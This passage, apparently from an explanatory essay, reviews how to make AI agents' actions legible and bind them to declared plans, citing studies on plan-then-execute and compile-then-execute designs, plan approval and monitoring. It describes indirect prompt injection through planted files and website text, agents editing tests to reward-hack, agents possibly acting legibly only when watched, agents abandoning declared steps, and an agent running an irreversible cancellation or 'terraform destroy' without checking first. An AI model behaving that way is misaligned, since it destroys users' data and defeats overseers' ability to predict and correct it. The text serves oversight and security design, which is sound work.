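People explained the agent's work in significantly more detail after using PISTA (p = 0.015), but they completed about as much of the task either way. PISTA also describes each step in plain language, so some of the added detail may have come from its text. Only six of the 16 participants used the feature that shows the formulas. The study therefore supports having the agent stop at meaningful steps more than having people read its actions instead of its words. One participant trusted PISTA enough that they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking, a risk with any display that makes an agent look careful.

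PISTA can show a change after making it because the user can go back. An irreversible step needs a preview, and agents don't reliably offer one. In one condition of *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B often went ahead with an irreversible cancellation even though the request also matched something else. In 63% of those runs, it mentioned the other match in its final message, after the cancellation.

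*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a dry run, in which the agent simulates its plan and shows the user the predicted changes before acting. It also recommends regular snapshots and an undo button for each reversible action. This is advice rather than a tested result, but it fits the cases above. A dry run of `rm -r reports/2025` could show the user that the command would delete four drafts, which "clearing away the old folder" leaves out. Ordinary software should produce the list, because a list written by the agent would be just another announcement of what it plans to do.

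According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the simplest products let the user only allow or deny a previewed action, while others let her edit its details or attach comments. Editing would let her keep the drafts and remove the rest.

A preview of one step can still mislead if the danger comes from combining several steps. An agent might be allowed to copy reports into a shared folder and to make that folder public, even though nobody wanted the reports published. One approval screen in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) links the proposed action to earlier ones and shows their combined effect.

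### Are actions better evidence than words?

An agent's actions have effects and sometimes use up resources, and the agent doesn't write the log that records them. The log is therefore a better record of what the agent has done than the agent's own report. It isn't necessarily a better guide to what the agent will do next, which is what a user watching an unfinished job wants to know.

An agent's private reasoning can be better evidence of intent than its actions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model checked coding agents for reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how their work was scored. The model detected substantially more of it when it could read the agents' reasoning than when it saw only their actions. A reader can see in a log that an agent edited a test and still not know whether the agent knew it was cheating. But the reasoning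 is incomplete and may not be truthful, and most users never see it.

Economists have compared words and actions directly, with people. In an experiment by Duffy and Feltovich (2006), in *Words, Deeds, and Lies*, one player announced a move, and the other saw both the announcement and what that player had done in the previous round with somebody else. The researchers then counted how often each clue matched the player's next move:

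| Game | Announcement matched | Previous action matched | Matched when the two agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (betraying always pays more) | 56% | 73% | 77% |
| Stag hunt (cooperating pays if the other does) | 89% | 89% | 96% |
| Chicken (each does best by doing the opposite) | 73% | 68% | 81% |

Players' past actions were clearly a better guide than their words only where the speaker had a strong reason to mislead. In all three games, words and actions together were more reliable than either alone. When the two conflicted, words were more informative than the saying "actions speak louder than words" suggests. Players who had just betrayed somebody but now promised to cooperate were more likely to cooperate than players who had just cooperated but now announced a betrayal. Perhaps people who announce a betrayal usually mean it, since they gain little by saying so.

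In an earlier experiment, Duffy and Feltovich (2000) showed players either a message from their partner or the partner's previous action, but not both. They conclude in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* that actions do speak louder in games where talk shouldn't be credible. Their prisoner's dilemma results hardly support this, because cooperation rose from 22% to 40% with either kind of information. The evidence for actions looks stronger in a trust game studied by Bracht and Feltovich, where seeing a partner's previous decision raised cooperation substantially and messages had little effect.

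In all these games, the action came from an earlier round with a different partner, so it is closer to an agent's track record than to the first steps of a job. The choice also affected the player's own earnings, whereas an agent gives up nothing by creating an empty archive folder. If agents that mean to delete the reports are just as likely to create the folder first as agents that mean to archive them, the folder's score falls from 2.5 to zero. The best answer is to look for steps that would prevent the agent from deleting the reports, such as giving up its permission to do so.

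Many honest steps serve several goals. After seeing a single move in a block-stacking problem, one of the models tested by Gusmão and colleagues gave every candidate goal the same likelihood, which was reasonable given so little evidence. But weak clues can accumulate. If each of four steps is twice as likely under archiving as under deleting, given the steps before it, together they favour archiving by 16 to 1. When the steps stay ambiguous, a specific sentence from the agent will clarify its purpose more than another ambiguous command.

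Legible routes can also be slow. When Persiani and Hellström let their planner choose among 200 plans instead of 50, with no penalty for length, the average gain in legibility rose from 1.31-fold to 1.54-fold, but plans grew from 1.36 to 2.09 times the shortest length. An extra tool call usually takes much less time than a detour by a robot arm. In software, the bigger drawback is the demand on the user's attention, as PISTA's early users found, so it makes sense to ask for that attention mainly before steps the user can't undo.

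The hardest objection is that an agent might act legibly only when it expects to be watched. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* describes how to plan robot movements that are clear to some observers and obscure to others, so legible planning doesn't itself prevent this. Random checks of the log would help if the agent couldn't predict them. Tool design is more dependable because it doesn't rely on the agent's cooperation. If an agent can delete files only through `delete_files`, that call will appear in the log even when the agent wants to hide what it is doing.

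## Architectures that bind actions to a declared plan

Well-chosen tools limit what an agent can do, but the agent still decides when to use them and may not follow the order it announced. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed, agents abandoned more than a quarter of their stated steps. A developer can prevent much of this by having separate software carry out the plan once the model has written it.

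### Planning first and acting afterwards

Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, describe this design, called plan-then-execute, in a guide for developers. It works like this:

1. A *planner*, usually a capable language model, receives the user's request and writes a complete plan before the agent calls any tool.
2. The plan is a formal object that software can read. It might be a list of records that each name a task and a tool, or a graph showing which steps need the results of which others.
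3. In some systems, a *verifier* checks the plan before anything runs. The verifier can be a person, another model or a program that applies fixed rules. If it finds a fault, the planner or a separate "refiner" corrects the plan.
4. An *executor* takes the steps one at a time and makes the tool calls.
5. If a step fails, some systems report the failure to the planner, which writes a new plan for the rest of the job.

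Del Rosario and colleagues recommend that an automated verifier use a different model or prompt from the planner's, so that it is less likely to repeat the planner's mistakes.

How tightly the plan binds the agent depends on the executor. If the executor is ordinary code that turns each step into one tool call, the plan determines every action. But the executor can also be a small agent with its own loop, which chooses how to carry out each step. Given the step "tidy the folder", it could archive the reports or delete them without departing from the plan.

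An agent in the ordinary loop can also write a plan, but the plan is just more text in its prompt, and the model might not make the next call it planned.

Suppose the tidying agent writes this plan:

| Step | Tool | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `list_files` | `reports/2025` |
| 2 | `create_folder` | `archive/2025` |
| 3 | `move_files` | everything found in step 1, to `archive/2025` |
| 4 | `list_files` | `archive/2025` |

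The folder contains a file named `OBSOLETE-delete-this-folder.txt`, which a colleague left there two years ago. In the ordinary loop, the model reads that name in the listing before it chooses its next call, and it might reasonably decide that the folder is worthless and run `rm`. In plan-then-execute, the executor passes the list of names to `move_files`, which moves the colleague's file to the archive with the reports.

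The same thing would happen if an attacker had planted the file. Hiding instructions in material that an agent will read is called indirect prompt injection, and resistance to it is the main security argument for plan-then-execute. The planner has finished before the agent reads any outside material, so an injected instruction can't add a step. Del Rosario and colleagues also advise giving the executor only the tool that its current step requires, so that an agent that is listing files can't delete them, whatever it reads.

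The executor also ignores useful information. Suppose the listing shows that someone edited three of the reports yesterday. An agent in the ordinary loop could leave those reports where they are, but the executor will move them unless the plan includes a condition about recent edits.

### Keeping to a plan that is only in view

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested how much difference the executor makes. They gave three models household tasks in a text simulation (ALFWorld), tasks on websites (Mind2Web and WebArena) and faults to repair in real software projects (SWE-bench Verified). Each model first declared which of four kinds of plan it would use:

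- *Predefined*: a fixed list of steps.
- *Sequential*: a list that the agent can revise after each result.
- *Hierarchical*: subgoals, divided into smaller tasks for separate workers.
- *Search*: several competing plans, each tried from a fresh start, after which a judge model picks the best attempt.

The researchers then compared an ordinary loop that had the plan in its prompt with executors built for each kind of plan. They also ran the loop without a plan.

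With the plan merely in view, agents often failed to keep to its order. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the three models:

| Benchmark | Order kept, all plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% |

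A run counted as keeping the order only if every step the researchers' program could check appeared in the log in the declared sequence, though other actions could come in between. This makes longer plans harder to pass. An agent that carried out each successive step 85% of the time would complete 44% of five-step plans and 20% of ten-step plans. Some of the measured declines were much steeper. On ALFWorld, Gemma-4-26B fell from 50% for plans of four or five steps to 5% for plans of six or seven.

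The percentages are also rough. When two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs, they agreed with each other only modestly (kappa = 0.35), and the program's judgments agreed with each person's about as well (0.31 and 0.34). The program also seems to penalise agents for revising sequential plans, even though these plans are meant to allow revision.

The specialised executors follow the declared structure by design, so Oota and colleagues didn't score them on order. The more interesting question is whether they got more done. These are the success rates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

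| Design | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, no plan | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Loop, plan in view | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Predefined executor | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Sequential executor | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Hierarchical executor | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Search executor | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Executor for the kind of plan the model declared | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

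The largest gains over the loop with a plan in view (0.92 against 0.48 on ALFWorld, and 0.44 against 0.36 on SWE-bench Verified) come from using the best executor for every task, which the researchers could identify only after trying all four. The search executor also makes three or four attempts at most tasks, but the extra attempts don't explain much of its lead on ALFWorld. When the same judge picked the best of three ordinary runs without a plan, success rose only from 0.44 to 0.53. A bigger problem for the tidying agent is that search has to reset the environment between attempts, and a shared drive can't be reset after a deletion.

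The predefined executor is the strictest test of binding, since it never changes the plan. Compared with the loop with a plan in view, DeepSeek did somewhat better with this executor on ALFWorld, about equally well on SWE-bench Verified and clearly worse on WebArena. Gemma gained much more from it on ALFWorld, rising from 0.15 to 0.52, perhaps because it did so badly with the ordinary loop. Finishing the plan didn't seem to matter much either. In software repairs, DeepSeek completed only 16% of the steps in its hierarchical plans within its budget, yet the hierarchical executor solved more of these tasks than any other. The study is therefore good evidence that specialised executors help agents succeed, but weaker evidence that keeping to the declared plan is the reason.

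Models were poor at choosing which kind of plan to use. In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark pairings, following the model's own choices did worse than using the best single kind of plan for every task. When Oota and colleagues randomly shuffled each model's choices among the tasks, success hardly changed, so the models seem to have favoured certain kinds of plan regardless of the task. Letting them reason before choosing didn't reliably help. Showing them eight examples usually did, and with reasoning switched on, the examples raised DeepSeek's success on ALFWorld from 0.66 to 0.81.

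A developer who can't replace the loop could remind the agent of its plan as it works. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent under eight variations of an instructed plan, and found that periodic reminders reduced plan violations and helped the agent succeed more often. It also found that the agent did worse with a poor plan than with no plan, which is a reason to check a plan before making an agent follow it more closely.

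### Fixing the program before reading the website

Compile-then-execute is a stricter version of the same idea, in which the plan is a computer program. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such agent, Baya. A model writes a Python program for the user's task without access to the live website, and tests it on made-up responses. A separate process then runs the program on the real site. Text from the site can fill in the program's variables or determine which of its existing branches run, but it can't add new operations.

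Suppose a user wants the highest-rated noise-cancelling headphones under $200 in her shopping cart. The program can search, discard anything too expensive, sort by rating and add the first result. The model can write this program without knowing which headphones are for sale. If a task requires judgement, such as deciding whether a review complains about small ear cups, the program can pass the text to a language model that has no tools and only returns an answer. Only 11 of 627 programs called such a model when they ran.

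Earlier compile-then-execute agents worked with small sets of documented tools, whose effects the planner could know in advance. Browsers are harder because what a click does depends on the current page, and many buttons appear only after earlier clicks. A website's programming interface, or API, is more stable but often incomplete. The forum software in the tests had only 16 API operations, which were enough for a third of its tasks and didn't include voting or replying. The documentation can also be misleading. One shop's instructions described product options as optional, but requests to buy clothes failed without a size and colour.

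Chow and colleagues dealt with this by hand. For each test website, they wrote a catalogue of trusted operations that recorded what each one needs, what it changes and how it can fail. Where the API lacked an operation, they wrote a small program that performs it through the browser. They then compared Baya with ordinary loops on 581 tasks and, separately, on tasks where an attacker had planted instructions on the site. The results average over several models:

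| | Baya | Loop with browser and API | Loop with browser only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 77.8% | 66.7% | 55.1% |
| Attacks that influenced the agent's actions | 0% | 16.2% | 25.5% |
| Average time per task | 327 seconds | 87 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Average cost per task | $0.70 | $0.34 | $0.16 |

The design should produce this zero, since the model that writes the program never sees the attacker's text. The result is a useful check that the software works as intended, but it doesn't measure protection against attacks outside the design's scope. The loops' results were also less bad than they sound, because attackers achieved their whole aim in at most 5.6% of attempts with any combination of model, agent and website.

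Baya's higher completion rate is more surprising, because the loop with API access had the same catalogue and could also use the browser. Chow and colleagues suggest that focused operations are easier to use than a mixture of clicks and calls, and that models are good at writing whole programs. Baya also spent twice as much per task and could rewrite a failed program up to three times, which probably helped. With GPT-5.6 Luna, however, the loop completed 89% of tasks on the shop's administration site and Baya 79%. Some jobs are easier in a browser, such as reordering an item, which takes one click there but a long series of API calls.

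### What a plan can bind

An executor can hold an agent to a plan in several respects, and each leaves something open:

| What the plan binds | How the software enforces it | What could still go wrong in the tidying job |
|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | The executor runs them in sequence | It moves the wrong files in the right order |
| Tools | Each step has access only to the tool it names | `move_files` puts the reports where the user can't open them |
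| Arguments (the files, addresses and amounts in a call) | The plan gives the values, or a fixed rule for finding them | The values are as planned, but the planner misunderstood what they refer to |
| Purpose | No general method | Every step goes to plan and the user still loses her reports |

Arguments are harder to bind than tools because many of them depend on what the agent finds. Del Rosario and colleagues give the example of an agent that looks up a company report on the web, summarises it and emails the summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the website can't make the agent send a different kind of message or call another tool. But they can put a malicious link in the report, and the agent will email it to the chief executive without departing from its plan.

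Mistakes cause the same trouble without any attacker. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), people used an agent for everyday tasks such as paying a credit card bill. The plan received the top quality rating in 717 cases, but the agent still got the wrong result in 235 of them, about a third. Nearly half of these failures came from a wrong value in a call, nearly half from the executor failing to produce a valid action, and only 2.6% from choosing the wrong tool. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, so current models would surely fail less often, but a list of planned steps won't reveal wrong values.

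An agent can get the order, tools and arguments right and still defeat the user's aim. Suppose the user wants last year's reports out of the way but needs them for an audit in the spring. The planner writes the four steps above, a verifier confirms that none of them deletes anything, and the user approves. The executor moves all 38 reports to `archive/2025`. But the company's drive automatically erases anything in `archive` after 30 days, so the reports are gone before the audit.

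Checking the agent's actions against its declared plan would find nothing wrong here, and neither would checking that the archive contained 38 readable files when the job ended. The plan itself rests on a wrong assumption about what the folder is for. Grigorev lost his course database in a similar way. Claude announced `terraform destroy` and then ran it, so an executor that enforced the announced plan would have run it too.

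Outside text can also change the outcome without changing the plan. If a seller fakes the ratings on a pair of headphones, Baya's program will still sort by rating and put the headphones in the user's cart. Chow and colleagues call this outcome manipulation and leave it out of scope.

In terms of the redundancy argument, binding mainly secures follow-through. It also guarantees part of accuracy, because a plan that software will carry out correctly describes the steps to come, though not necessarily the aim behind them. Both guarantees apply to the plan, not to what the agent tells the user about it. If a model summarises a 200-line program as "I'll archive your old reports", the summary is an ordinary announcement with neither guarantee. As with a dry run, the user would be safer with a list of operations that ordinary software extracts from the program.

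### Asking the user to approve the plan

No software can check a plan against everything the user wants, so the obvious remedy is to show the user the plan. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulcal, 2025) describes a framework that does this for scientific and industrial equipment. It produces a full plan before calling any tool and records which steps depend on others. When plan review is on, the operator can approve, edit or reject individual steps. The framework can also pause before it runs generated code.

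Osprey runs in the control room of the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in California that supplies X-rays to more than 40 experimental stations. One operator wanted to know whether changing the gap in certain magnetic devices affected the size of the beam. The system had to look up the range of gaps recorded over three days, write a script to move each device through that range and back, take measurements at 30 points and plot the results. An expert would need a couple of hours to prepare this by hand.

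The operator reviews the plan before the system has looked up the range, so approving the plan doesn't approve the numbers that will move the magnets. The deployment therefore also requires explicit approval for every step that controls the machine, and by then the script contains the numbers. The successful measurement is encouraging, but one success isn't enough to estimate how often operators notice a bad plan.

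He and colleagues measured this with 248 non-experts recruited online. Each person worked through six simulated tasks, three with a good starting plan and three with a flawed one. Some could edit the plan, some could correct each action as it ran, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

Reading a plan hardly helped people tell whether it was good. The published averages imply that people who couldn't edit the plans trusted good and flawed ones alike about 87% of the time. This comparison slightly understates their judgment, because one of the flawed plans usually worked anyway. But another never worked unless somebody edited it, and about 85% of people trusted that one too.

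The task in that case was to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions in one step, but the executor made only one call per step, so it always missed one of them. The plan made sense as English, so a reader could find the fault only by remembering from the tutorial how the executor would interpret it. He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted action beside each step of the plan, which would have shown one transaction where the user expected two.

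Letting people edit the plans didn't make their trust more accurate. Their edits improved the currency plan a little, and success on that task rose from zero to between 10% and 13%. But they also made the good plans worse, with scores falling from 5.0 to averages between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale. As a result, success on a task about setting alarms fell from over 90% to about 80%. People who edited plans also found the work more demanding and frustrating. One participant admitted mostly leaving the plans alone because "they looked fine".

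Correcting actions during execution worked better in one task, which involved a trip to Japan. The plan was good, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Success was 6% when the agent ran alone and 23% when people could step in. In the other tasks, the effects were small and inconsistent.

Accelerator operators know their equipment and have much more at stake than someone earning a five-pence bonus per correct result, so they may well review plans more carefully. Still, a well-written plan can easily mislead a careful reader. Oota and colleagues had a model rate the quality of plans and found almost no relation between the ratings and the agent's success. Relying on a single approval at the start therefore seems unwise, especially for steps whose details the agent hasn't yet worked out. The user of the tidying agent would do better to approve the general plan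 quickly and then look closely at the list of files just before the agent moves or deletes them.

### When the plan has to change

A fixed plan can reflect only what the planner knew when writing it, so some jobs can't be planned in advance. If a user asks an agent to open an email from her boss and follow the instructions in it, the agent can't know the steps until it has read the email. Chow and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found no such tasks in WebArena, but benchmark tasks are more clearly defined than real requests. The researchers think the ordinary loop is still preferable for websites that change constantly, for open-ended exploration and for jobs that span many sites.

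For most other work, the planner can write conditions into the plan in advance, such as "skip any file that someone edited this week". The agent stays bound to the plan but can still respond to what it finds, as long as the plan covers the situation. When it doesn't, the agent needs to replan, and a developer has to decide what may trigger replanning and what information the planner may receive. If the planner reads everything the agent has found, an attacker's text can influence the new plan, which removes much of the protection. Baya replans only after an error, at most three times, and the planner receives only the old program and a restricted error message. The message can state that an order lacks a quantity, for example, but can't include a product review. If the task needs something the program can't handle, Chow and colleagues propose that the agent stop, explain the problem and let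 the user make a new request.

Participants in the study by He et al., by contrast, could not change the plan once execution began, so anyone who noticed the missing currency transaction at that point could not add it.

Replanning also weakens any approval the user gave, because even a justified revision differs from the plan they approved. If an agent can rewrite its plan freely, the plan barely constrains what it does, even if it follows each version exactly.

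A revised plan should at least include what the agent has already done, which steps have changed, and what the agent found that made the change necessary. Software can produce most of this by comparing the old and new plans and quoting the error or result that led to the revision. The person overseeing the agent needs to see the revised plan before the new steps run, at least if any of them are irreversible.

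Asking her to approve every revision would be tiresome, and she would probably soon approve them without reading. A sensible rule would let the agent go ahead if the new plan uses only the tools she approved, on the same files and for the same purpose, and require it to ask otherwise. Suppose the tidying agent can't move the reports because the archive disk is full. It could move them in smaller batches as space becomes free and tell her about the delay, but it should ask before deleting the 2019 archive to make room.
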